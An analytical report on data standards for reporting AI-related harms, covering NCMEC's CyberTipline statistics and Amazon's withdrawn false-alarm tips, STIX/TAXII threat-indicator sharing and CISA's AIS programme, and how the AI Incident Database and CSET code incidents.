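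Pfefferkorn went further and concluded that tips about AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That seems to go too far, because the 105,000 tips from everyone except Amazon already exceeded the total for all of 2024. Growth outside Amazon may have been even faster than that comparison suggests. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 tips in 2024, and if NCMEC counted those as AI-related, everyone else sent only about 36,000 that year. But more tips do not necessarily mean more abuse. NCMEC attributes part of the 2024 rise to more AI companies reporting, and to companies starting to report prompts and uploads as well as finished images.

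### What the full year contained

NCMEC initially counted 1.5 million AI-related tips for 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a summary from March, it divided up the rest:

| What the tip concerned | Tips, at least |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
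| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 133,000 |

NCMEC has since cut the total to "more than 400,000" and raised the unclear category to more than 200,000, without giving a reason for either change. The lower total presumably reflects Amazon's later withdrawal of nearly all its tips. The first breakdown added up to only about 330,000 tips instead of about 400,000, and the new figure for the unclear category fills most of that gap. So even without Amazon's false alarms, NCMEC cannot tell what AI had to do with about half of the tips it counts as AI-related.

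NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 tips involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM, which matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table. In August 2026, Google vice president Brooks (2026) described 182,000 tips as "involving AI-generated content" in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, without mentioning attempts. Only the description of the 7,000 category requires AI-generated CSAM to exist.

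Researchers who use any of these totals should record the date they copied them. In a note on its data, NCMEC warns that its counts are never fully fixed, because companies send further information and NCMEC's analysts reclassify tips.

### Why nobody could act on Amazon's tips

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's tips included neither the suspect file nor its hash value. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told Bloomberg that Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it, or whether it was still online. A detective with one of these tips could not look at the image, search for its hash, or ask a website who had uploaded it. NCMEC told Congress that none of the 1.1 million tips was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

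Most of the tips also didn't involve anything illegal. To catch altered copies of known images, companies also use hashes that are similar for similar-looking images. They set a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

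Amazon's staff later reviewed the flagged material. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 detections as CSAM, or about one in 250. It withdrew the other 1,093,671 tips, equal to about 5% of all tips the CyberTipline received in 2025.

The software did this even though it was rarely wrong. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. Even if that means only two billion, the software raised a false alarm on fewer than one item in 1,800. But known CSAM was so much rarer that the false alarms far outnumbered the correct matches. Amazon could easily have discovered this by having staff open 100 flagged files at random, since they would probably have found no CSAM.

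The review also changes the January story. Pfefferkorn first wrote that all 380,000 of Amazon's tips from early 2025 had flagged known CSAM, then added an update about the false alarms. If the error rate was the same all year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 were correct. The 78% figure still holds, because false alarms aren't AI-generated CSAM either.

### Amazon, NCMEC or the form

In its defence, Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had set up a separate reporting channel in 2024 and warned NCMEC then that the tips would not contain enough information to act on, because the scanned data came from third parties. The channel was meant to keep these tips from diluting Amazon's others.

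It was reasonable to keep the tips apart, but later evidence weakened Amazon's claim that it lacked the necessary data. By April 2026, Amazon had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed CSAM, where it could find them. NCMEC also told Congress that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. So the data was missing at least partly because Amazon chose not to keep it. By August, Amazon had people checking detections before it filed tips, and its tips included web addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

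It is less clear how much NCMEC knew. It complained to Congress that Amazon had not been open about finding CSAM in training data, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account of its 2024 warning. Tips from Amazon's AI division had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. McNulty says NCMEC made it "really clear" to Amazon that nobody could act on the tips, but NCMEC says it learned about the false alarms only in January 2026.

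Pfefferkorn blames Amazon too, but argues that the form itself has to change. NCMEC designs the form, and had known since at least February 2025 that companies meant different things by ticking the box. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text box, but one that sends hundreds of thousands of automated tips is unlikely to do so. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation that would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that even a better form would depend on what companies put in it, and wrote of Amazon, "They choose not to give detail."

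Each side is right about different missing facts. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package generated from NCMEC's technical specification, shows that in March 2026 companies could already enter a file's original web address, its hash and whether anyone had viewed it. NCMEC did not need to redesign anything for Amazon to supply those. But there was no field for how the company had detected a file or whether it came from training data.

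Amazon could still have explained this once, in the form's text box for wording that a company wants to include in every tip. Two sentences about training data and false alarms would have been enough. NCMEC could also have prevented much of the public confusion by publishing the tips from Amazon's AI division separately in its AI statistics.

Amazon may not have ticked the "Generative AI" box, although Pfefferkorn assumes that it did. The box applies to an individual file, and Amazon's tips had no files attached. NCMEC also counted only 11,000 files that companies had marked as AI-generated, too few to include a million from Amazon. NCMEC may have counted the tips as AI-related because they came from an account called Amazon AI Services. Its statistics refer to tips with a "generative AI nexus", which is broad enough to include tips from such an account. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff asked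 NCMEC to define the phrase and give separate counts for chatbot conversations and AI-generated images by July 22 (Ossoff, 2026). NCMEC does not appear to have published an answer.

### Replacing one box with four fields

A better form would ask four questions about each AI-related tip and offer a short list of answers to each question. The questions should apply to the whole tip, because a typed request has no file to label.

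| Field | Choices |
|---|---|
| AI's role | Our AI system made or altered it; it looks AI-made; a user uploaded it to an AI system; a user asked for it and got nothing; it was in training data; other; unknown |
| How the company detected it | Exact hash match; near match; software that judges new content; user complaint; staff search |
| Human review | Someone viewed all of it; someone viewed part of it; someone once viewed an identical copy; nobody |
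| Where it was | User's account or chat; public web page; data from a supplier; unknown |

Companies should be able to pick several answers for AI's role, since a user can upload an existing image and get a new, AI-generated one back. The first two answers are separate because an AI company can check its own logs, whereas a photo-sharing service usually has to judge by how the image looks.

Here is how Amazon's tips and three invented ones would look. A company could tick the existing box for any of the four.

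| Tip | AI's role | Detection | Human review | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scan, 2025 | In training data | Near match | Nobody | Public web page |
| A chatbot refuses a typed request for abuse images | User asked and got nothing | Software that judges new content | Someone viewed all of it | User's chat |
| A user uploads a known image to an AI editor, which blocks it | User uploaded it | Exact hash match | Someone once viewed an identical copy | User's account |
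| A photo-sharing service finds a new image that seems artificial | Looks AI-made | Software that judges new content | Someone viewed all of it | User's account |

A journalist counting AI-generated images would now count only the last of the four tips. A detective could see that the third tip concerns a real child in a known image, and that the user may have other files. NCMEC would see a million near matches that nobody had reviewed, and would have good reason to ask Amazon for a sample before publishing a total.

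Even with the four fields, police could not have acted on Amazon's tips without the file and its web address. But the fields would have taken Amazon very little work, because the answers were almost always the same and an engineer could have set them once for the whole channel. They would take more work where a moderator has to answer for each tip, and some moderators would pick "unknown" out of habit. Before introducing the fields, NCMEC should ask staff at several companies to fill them in for the same sample tips and check whether their answers agree.

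The most dangerous error would be to mark a photograph of a real child as AI-made, because police might then leave it until later. A "looks AI-made" label should therefore help to rank a tip but never be enough to close it.

As of March 2026, Boostport's package still had a single yes/no field for generative AI. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, an undated manual for a content moderation tool, also lists only one such label. Some companies have improved their tips anyway. X.AI now includes the user's image prompt when there is one. Google has begun to tag likely AI-generated images automatically, but stresses that a tag is not a final determination.

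Google's software tagged about 50,000 files in 30 days, more than four times as many as all companies had marked in the previous three years. Tag counts for 2026 will show a huge rise, much of it from Google's new software.

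## How cyber defenders exchange threat data by machine

Banks, hospitals and government agencies warn one another about hackers, and their software sends and processes many of these warnings without anyone opening them. If one bank's security software detects a program on an employee's laptop contacting a criminal's server, other banks' firewalls can block that server's address a few minutes later. This requires all the programs involved to use the same format, and a widely used one is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression).

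STIX does several things that the CyberTipline form does badly. With STIX, software can recognise that two firms have reported the same address, a sender can withdraw a mistaken warning, and each piece of data has a label showing who may receive it. But when the US government ran a national programme for exchanging warnings by machine, many warnings contained too little information to use, and participation later fell by more than half.

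### Small linked records instead of one form

OASIS (2021), a nonprofit standards body, published STIX 2.1 and its companion TAXII 2.1 in June 2021. They build on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. STIX defines what a warning contains, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) carries it over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use.

A TAXII server keeps warnings in collections, and a member's software requests new ones from the server. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, an operator can organise collections around groups of firms that trust each other. OASIS plans "channels" that would push warnings to subscribers, but TAXII 2.1 only reserves the keywords for them. A firm whose software checks a collection once an hour will therefore get a new warning half an hour late on average.

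A STIX message consists of small records called objects. Each object has a type, which determines its fields. These four are the most relevant to incident reports:

| Object | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A fact about a computer or network | The address 198.51.100.3 |
| Indicator | A pattern to look for, and when to look for it | Any connection to 198.51.100.3 since 1 March |
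| Sighting | That someone saw a threat already on record | A retailer saw it 50 times |
| Incident | An event, such as a break-in | "Incident 43" |

Other objects describe things such as malware, attackers and victims, and relationships link the objects together. In an example from OASIS's specification, an indicator contains the hash of a file, a separate object names the malware as Poison Ivy, and a relationship called "indicates" links the indicator to the malware. Other organisations can add links later without editing the original records. For example, an analyst who works out in June which gang used an address can attach that finding to a warning from March.

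STIX gives senders less freedom in some fields than in others. It requires every time to be in UTC, the worldwide reference time, which prevents senders from leaving out the time zone. Many platforms leave it out of their tips to NCMEC. For many categories, OASIS suggests a list of terms, so that one firm doesn't write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector". But a sender may use its own term, and a recipient's software may ignore any term it doesn't know. Senders can therefore name a new kind of attack immediately, although few recipients may be able to filter by the new name at first.

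### The incident record is nearly empty

The STIX incident object offers little for reporting AI incidents, and OASIS calls it "a stub". Apart from fields that many STIX objects share, such as an identifier and dates, it has only a required name and an optional description. An employer reporting the $25 million deepfake fraud could enter "Video call fraud" as the name and a paragraph of text as the description, but would have no field for the loss or for whether the bank recovered the money. The employer also could not add a custom field called "severity", because OASIS has reserved that word for future use.

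The committee behind STIX publishes a separate extension that fills much of this gap. It adds fields for the state of the investigation and whether the attack succeeded, along with objects for events, impacts and the responders' tasks. The employer could then record the call and the transfer as two events with their own times, the $25 million as an impact, and the request to freeze the receiving account as a task.

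However, a recipient's software may ignore an extension it doesn't recognise, or reject the whole message. An extension for AI incidents would have the same problem until enough security products supported it.

It makes sense that STIX's designers put more work into indicators. Indicators often go first to a program, such as a firewall, that uses them to determine whether to block a connection, and a loss figure doesn't help with that.

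### Two firms report the same address

Suppose a hospital and a retailer independently find malware contacting 198.51.100.3, and both send STIX messages to the same sharing group.

Each firm's software creates an observable for the address and computes its identifier from the address itself. It writes the address in a standard way, as `{"value":"198.51.100.3"}`, and combines that text with a fixed code that all STIX programs can use. It then computes a hash of the result. Because both firms start from the same text and code, they get the same identifier:

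`ipv4-addr--28bb3599-77cd-5a82-a950-b5bc3caf07c4`

When a recipient's database receives two observables with the same identifier, it can keep just one, without the hospital and the retailer contacting each other or anyone comparing their reports.

The hospital's and the retailer's observables can merge safely because they contain no opinions. STIX gives an observable no field for its author, its date of creation or anyone's confidence in it.

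Indicators do contain opinions, and each firm's software normally gives its indicator a random identifier. The two reports might look like this:

| | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Observable's identifier | ipv4-addr--28bb3599… | The same |
| Indicator's identifier | Random | Random, so different |
| What the firm thinks the address does | Controls infected computers | Scans networks for weaknesses |
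| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 85 | 30 |
| Valid until | 1 April | Not given |
| Who may receive it | The wider security community | The recipient's organisation and its clients |

A program that merged the two indicators would have to choose between the firms' judgments of what the threat is, when the warning should end and who may see it. Keeping both indicators is better. If each firm has linked its indicator to the data behind it, an analyst can find both through the shared address and judge between them.

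An analyst who decides that two indicators have the same meaning can connect them with a "duplicate-of" relationship. OASIS does not specify which of the two is the duplicate or what a recipient should do about it.

Computed identifiers also fail more easily than this example suggests. STIX lets a firm write the same address as either 198.51.100.3 or 198.51.100.3/32, but the two forms produce different identifiers, so the observables don't merge. A file's identifier depends on its name as well as its hash, so the same malware saved as "invoice.exe" at one firm and "photo.exe" at another counts as two files. Two firms that both leave out the name can still get different identifiers if they use different hash functions.

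OASIS had trouble with this too. Its list of corrections, *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), shows that it updated the identifiers in the specification's examples to match those that a STIX software library computes. Anyone who designs computed identifiers for AI incident reports should publish a few dozen test inputs with the correct identifiers, so that programmers can check their software before it sends anything.

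### Counting repeats with sightings

Now suppose the hospital sent its indicator first, and the retailer's firewall had already loaded it when the malware arrived. The retailer's software can send a sighting that points to the hospital's indicator and gives a count, such as 50, so the retailer doesn't need to write a new indicator. The retailer can add when and where it saw the threat and the raw data, or leave these details out if they are sensitive. It can also send a count of zero to tell the others that it looked and found nothing.

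This would suit platforms that send NCMEC a tip for every attempted upload. If a person tried to post the same video 60 times, the platform could send one tip and a sighting with a count of 59, instead of 60 tips. It would still need to send a new tip if the person uploaded something different.

Recipients can count the same sightings twice. If the hospital reports 8 sightings, the retailer reports 50, and the sharing group then sends everyone a summary of 58, a recipient who adds all three gets 116. STIX has a field that marks a sighting as a summary, so software can leave it out of the sum.

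### Correcting and withdrawing a warning

Every indicator has an identifier, a creation time and a modification time. When the sender corrects an indicator, the identifier stays the same and the modification time changes. Recipients keep the version with the latest modification time, even if the messages arrive out of order.

Only the organisation that created an indicator may issue a new version. Another firm that wants to change it must create a new one, preferably with a link to the original. A firm that passes an indicator on unchanged must keep the original identifier, so recipients who get the same warning from three suppliers can tell it has a single origin. But if each supplier rewrites the description, recipients get three indicators, which can look like three independent warnings if the suppliers don't add links.

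A sender can also permanently mark an indicator as revoked. If the tip form had included a field like this, Amazon could have withdrawn its false alarms by machine, and anyone with copies could have removed them automatically. But STIX does not specify what recipients must do with revoked data, so a firewall that was never programmed to check the field may keep blocking an innocent company's address.

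### Colours for who may see what

The best-known sharing markings are the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. Its 2022 version has five levels:

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
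| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of that organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX 2.1 is a year older than version 2.0 of the Traffic Light Protocol, so its only built-in sharing labels are red, amber, green and white, the former name for clear. A sender who wants to use the newer AMBER+STRICT label in STIX needs an extension.

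A sender can mark a whole object with one colour or give its fields different colours. In OASIS's example, an indicator's name is green, its description amber and its pattern red. This would be useful for AI incidents, because detectives and researchers need different parts of the same report. A company could mark the year and type of harm as clear, for researchers, and the receiving bank account as red, for one detective. That seems better than keeping the whole report secret because of one sensitive field.

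However, the markings are only instructions. A recipient can still forward a red report, so the sender has to rely on the recipient's honesty or on a contract. The colours also don't cover how recipients may use the information, such as in court or to train an AI model. A sender can add such conditions in a sentence, but software generally can't act on them.

### Stale, harmless and unexplained indicators

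Sending warnings by machine takes so little effort that recipients can easily get more than they can check. They need ways to discard the useless ones without reading them.

One way to remove outdated indicators, such as IP addresses that criminals no longer use, is to let them expire. An indicator must have a start date, but its end date is optional, and without one it stays valid indefinitely. Criminals often rent an address for a short time, and the next customer may be legitimate. If a feed (a continuing supply of indicators) adds 1,000 addresses a day and none expire, a firewall using it will have a list of 365,000 addresses after a year. If each expires after 30 days, the list levels off at 30,000. The shorter list will miss some criminals who return to an old address. File hashes can safely last much longer because a malicious file stays malicious.

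A sender can give an indicator a confidence score from 0 to 100. A missing score means that the sender's confidence is unknown, not zero. These scores are less useful than they seem because one firm's 70 may be only as reliable as another firm's 40. Recipients can check by tracking how often each sender's indicators turn out to be right. If only 400 of the 1,000 indicators a sender scored at 70 were right, a recipient should treat that sender's 70 as a 40.

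Recipients can also check indicators against lists of values known to be harmless. Malware often contacts a popular website to see whether the computer is online. Software that records every address the malware contacted may list that website as a threat, and blocking it could disrupt work across a company. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, comes with "warning lists" of such values, including the addresses of large public services. A match is a good reason to recheck an indicator, but it doesn't prove that the indicator is wrong, because criminals use public services too.

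The biggest problem is missing context. An analyst who sees only "198.51.100.3, malicious" can't tell whether the address scans networks from outside, which happens constantly and rarely needs a response, or controls infected computers. In the second case, a single connection to it from inside the company probably means that one of the company's machines is infected, and somebody should look at it the same day.

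STIX can record plenty of this context but doesn't require any of it. A valid indicator needs only a pattern, the language it is written in, a start date and a few technical fields. The indicator's name, description and kind of threat are optional.

### Feeds that barely overlap

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes, supplied by companies and volunteers. Feeds described as covering the same kind of threat often had little in common, and larger feeds weren't reliably better. Few suppliers explained how they collected their data, and many entries were labeled only "malicious" or "suspicious".

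Paid feeds have the same problem. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both suppliers said they tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. When both suppliers did have an indicator, one got it about a month after the other on average.

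Feeds can be accurate even when they overlap little, since each supplier may be seeing a different small part of a very large set of threats. Suppose two suppliers each pick 1,000 addresses at random from all those one gang uses, and 30 addresses appear on both lists. Each supplier has then found about 3% of the gang's addresses, and the gang has about 33,000 in total (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30).

Real suppliers watch different customers' networks rather than picking at random, and they may disagree about which attacks a gang carried out, so the calculation can't give a reliable total for a real gang. But a company that subscribes to one feed and gets no alerts should not conclude that it is safe.

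Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. They were less bothered by poor coverage than earlier research had assumed. Their analysts had little time, and they valued suppliers that helped them use it well. The sample is small and includes only people whose employers had already decided to buy feeds. Still, police officers with CyberTipline queues have much the same complaint, which suggests that a few well-explained reports are often more useful than a long list.

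### How Automated Indicator Sharing lost its members

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. The programme passes unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures between the government and private firms in real time, and it served more than 300 partners in 2020, according to Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022). Federal law requires inspectors general to report to Congress on such sharing every two years, so more is publicly known about AIS than about most sharing programmes.

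In its early years, AIS grew in members and volume but made little progress on quality. Few members shared their own indicators, and CISA lacked enough staff for outreach, guidance and training.

The inspector general of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found much the same in an audit of 2019 and 2020. Participation had risen and the amount of shared information had jumped, but the quality of that information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*). Members told the auditors that most indicators had too little context to help them decide what to do.

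The DHS OIG (2022) audit recommended that CISA finish upgrading its system, hire staff, encourage members to comply with their sharing agreements, and create a formal reporting process with quality controls. Adding more fields to STIX would probably have helped little, because it already had places for the missing context. Somebody still had to find out what each address was doing and record it.

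The number of participants in the programme then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

The loss of members can't be the whole explanation. If every member had shared equally, the 56% fall in participation would have cut the volume by about 56%, but the average number of indicators per remaining member also fell, by about 84%. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of security concerns, which would fit this pattern if that partner had supplied much of the data. The CyberTipline has a similar dependence on one source, Meta, which sent most of its tips in 2023.

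The auditors also blamed CISA for lacking a proper strategy to recruit and keep members. They could not tell whether AIS was worth its cost. CISA said it had spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but it had no detailed breakdown, according to the news site The Record. If all $35 million had gone to AIS, that would be about $260,000 per remaining member, but the true figure could be far lower.

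CISA responded to the 2024 audit by promising improvements. In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the DHS inspector general found that CISA had met the legal requirements but still had no final plan for the continued use of AIS. The report is dated 26 September 2025, four days before the law behind the programme was due to expire.

Counts of members and indicators are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the warnings stopped any attacks. CISA could learn more by asking members to report sightings, the times they encounter a shared indicator. If nobody sees an indicator within six months, it probably wasn't worth sending, although attackers may have abandoned the address because so many firms had blocked it. Sightings would at least show CISA which suppliers send indicators that other members later encounter.

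### Removing personal data before sharing

Threat data can include personal details, and companies worry that customers will sue them for sharing it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from such lawsuits if they share indicators under its rules. The Act also required Homeland Security to set up a way for federal agencies to receive threat data from outside the government, according to HSToday's *OIG*.

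Before sharing threat data, a company must find and remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. For example, a phishing email tries to trick an employee into giving up a password. In a report about one, the sender's address and the link to the fake login page are part of the threat, but the names of the employees who received the email usually aren't.

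Separate fields make it much easier to remove private details from a report. STIX stores an email's sender, recipients, subject and text separately, so a program can delete the recipients and keep the rest. STIX also lets a company report suspicious traffic without giving the address of its own computer. But a program that deletes only the recipient field will miss an opening line such as "Dear Maria, about your surgery on Tuesday". Somebody has to read the text, or the company has to trust software to find the personal details in it.

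Replacing an IPv4 address with its computed identifier doesn't hide it either. There are only about 4.3 billion such addresses, so anyone with a decent computer could calculate every identifier and find the match. The same would be true of phone numbers, so a designer who wants to protect them needs a secret key as well as a hash.

The legal protection has been less stable than the format. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026. A company should check whether the protection is in force before relying on it, because even a gap of a few weeks may lead its lawyers to stop the sharing.

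### Why a conversation is harder to match than an address

Software that uses STIX can compute an identifier for an email from its sender, subject and text. If a fraudster sends the same email to a thousand companies, the companies' reports will share an identifier and can be merged. But if the fraudster has an AI model reword the email for each company, the reports will contain a thousand different identifiers, even though the trick is the same.

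Software can look for similar rather than identical text, but a loose threshold would produce false alarms, as Amazon's did. Matching the sentences that sextortion gangs reuse would stop working once the gangs used a model to reword them.

Conversations are also harder to interpret than network traffic. Traffic to a criminal's control server is suspicious whoever sends it, but a question about how long a drug stays in the blood may come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner. A pattern that matches the question will match all three. The evidence that distinguishes them may be ten messages earlier or missing from the conversation entirely.

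The 2015 Act would not fit such reports well. It covers cybersecurity threats, so it probably protects a company that shares a phishing email but not one that shares a romance scammer's chats. Its rule on personal data would also be hard to apply, because the scammer may have been exploiting the victim's name, illness or savings. An investigator may not understand the scam if the company removes those details, but every recipient will see them if it doesn't.

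Investigators can often exactly match the accounts, email addresses, websites, payment details and files linked to a conversation, and AI companies already publish some indicators of this kind. An AI model could also compare two conversations and judge whether they belong to the same scheme. But another model or analyst might dispute that judgement, so a report should record it as STIX records an indicator, with an author, a confidence score and a way to withdraw it.

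## The AI Incident Database and how researchers code its cases

Most researchers can't see police tips or private threat feeds, so those who study how AI systems fail rely heavily on public collections of news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, said it held 6,173 reports in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop in May 2026. A report is a source document, usually a news article, and editors had attached these reports to roughly 1,460 incidents, about four per incident.

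The AI Incident Database is good evidence that particular kinds of failure happen, but many people also use it to judge how often they happen, and it is poor evidence for that.

### What gets in

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor reviews it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. This is broader than the OECD's definition because it includes near misses and doesn't require proof of harm.

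The editor checks that the source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or a credible near miss, with adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm, meaning the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The $25 million deepfake fraud clearly qualifies, but a leak of staff data from a company's AI training programme doesn't if it was caused by a failure of ordinary access controls.

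The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss when someone or something outside the AI system prevents the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. It usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked, such as a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down. Researchers studying which safeguards work will therefore find few examples of built-in safeguards succeeding.

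The database records risks without an event as "issues", a category that roughly matches the OECD's hazards, excluding near misses. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains the need for this category using reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Editors had at least nine such reports, but there was no known case of the software misidentifying anyone. Without a second category, they would have had to reject the reports or stretch the definition of an incident.

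### One event, many articles

Editors add later articles, lawsuits or regulators' notices about the same event to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the database still has one incident. Editors date it by when the event happened rather than when an article was published.

The AI Incident Database keeps extra articles about an incident because accounts of it often conflict. More articles also include more of the words people might search for, according to the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020).

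Repeated failures are harder to catalog. If the checkpoint software misidentified 500 people, 500 separate records would overwhelm the editors. McGregor and his co-authors proposed calling the repeats "variants" when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Each variant gets a number under the original incident, so AIID:900.2 would be a variant of a hypothetical incident 900. The AIID prefix lets other databases use the same numbering scheme without creating duplicate identifiers.

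Editors can still create a new incident if merging would hide a different place, actor or official response. If they don't know which system was involved, they usually link the two records as related instead. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on editorial choices. For example, the database counts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped accuse thousands of families of fraud, as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that an editor could treat each family's case as its own incident, and that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

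### A law firm's motion becomes a record

One real entry concerns Sullivan & Cromwell, a US law firm whose emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy contained AI-generated errors. A submitter enters the source's web address, title, author, dates and full text, and leaves the incident number blank because the event is new. An editor compares the text with the original and searches for existing records under the firm and the case name. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the remaining fields. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, they would look roughly like this:

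| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident date | The day the firm filed the motion |
| Deployer (who used the AI) | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; law firms |
| Developer (who built it) | A named company only if a source identifies it |
| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; courts; parties in this case; parties to legal proceedings |
| Systems | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

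Pairing each specific name with a general class takes little effort, and it helps both readers looking for a particular firm and researchers who want every case involving law firms.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that the basic record has no fields for the system's version, the severity of the harm or its cause. Outside researchers add some of this information by coding the incidents, which means reading the articles and filling in a taxonomy's fixed-choice fields.

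### What a CSET coder has to decide

The most developed of these taxonomies comes from CSET at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm it experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. The presence of an AI system isn't enough without that link. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance, so CSET excludes that case. It includes the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

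The coder then separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights. For tangible harm, the coder also has to say how close it came. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light:

- It hits a pedestrian (harm event).
- The pedestrian jumps clear at the last second (near miss).
- The junction is empty (issue, because the same failure could hurt someone later).

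CSET stopped making this distinction for intangible harm because the articles rarely contain enough detail. Its coders also disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had happened. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointing broadcast, and others would say the referee suffered emotional distress.

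CSET stopped coding in June 2024, so it never coded the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, but a coder would need a lot of judgment to answer its questions about the case. The AI system and the harmed parties are fairly clear, while financial loss is harder to determine. Paying lawyers to deal with the errors would be a tangible harm, but a news article might not mention the expense. The coder might also be unsure whether invented legal material counts as misinformation, which CSET treats as an intangible harm.

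Two people independently coded each incident, a colleague reviewed the result, and CSET rechecked a random selection. They coded nearly 300 incidents in two years, about a fifth of the number in the database by spring 2026.

The definition of harm that researchers use can change how sectors compare. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* count the coded incidents by sector, both for all incidents and for only those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Education has 15 incidents and law enforcement has 16 in the full count, but only 6 and 14 of these meet the definition. A researcher using the full count would conclude that AI causes about as much trouble in schools as in policing, while one using only the incidents that meet the definition would conclude that it causes more than twice as much in policing.

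A separate taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Coders mark each label as known or potential. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential, according to *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). That is a lot of guesswork, but researchers can filter it out. The database hosts several taxonomies, and nobody has applied any of them to every incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. Researchers who compare causes with harms can therefore use only the incidents coded for both.

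### How often coders agree

CSET does not appear to have published a figure for agreement between its coders. Paeth and colleagues say only that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents and reports how well three of its authors agreed when they coded the same five incidents. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with an average of 0.71, and they disagreed most about harm. Five incidents is a very small sample. The coders had also designed the taxonomy, so other people using it would probably agree less.

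*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses the Jaccard index to measure how closely coders agreed when labeling how companies and others responded to incidents. The index divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks "apology" and "product change" and the other picks "product change" and "lawsuit", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The study's two human coders scored 0.66.

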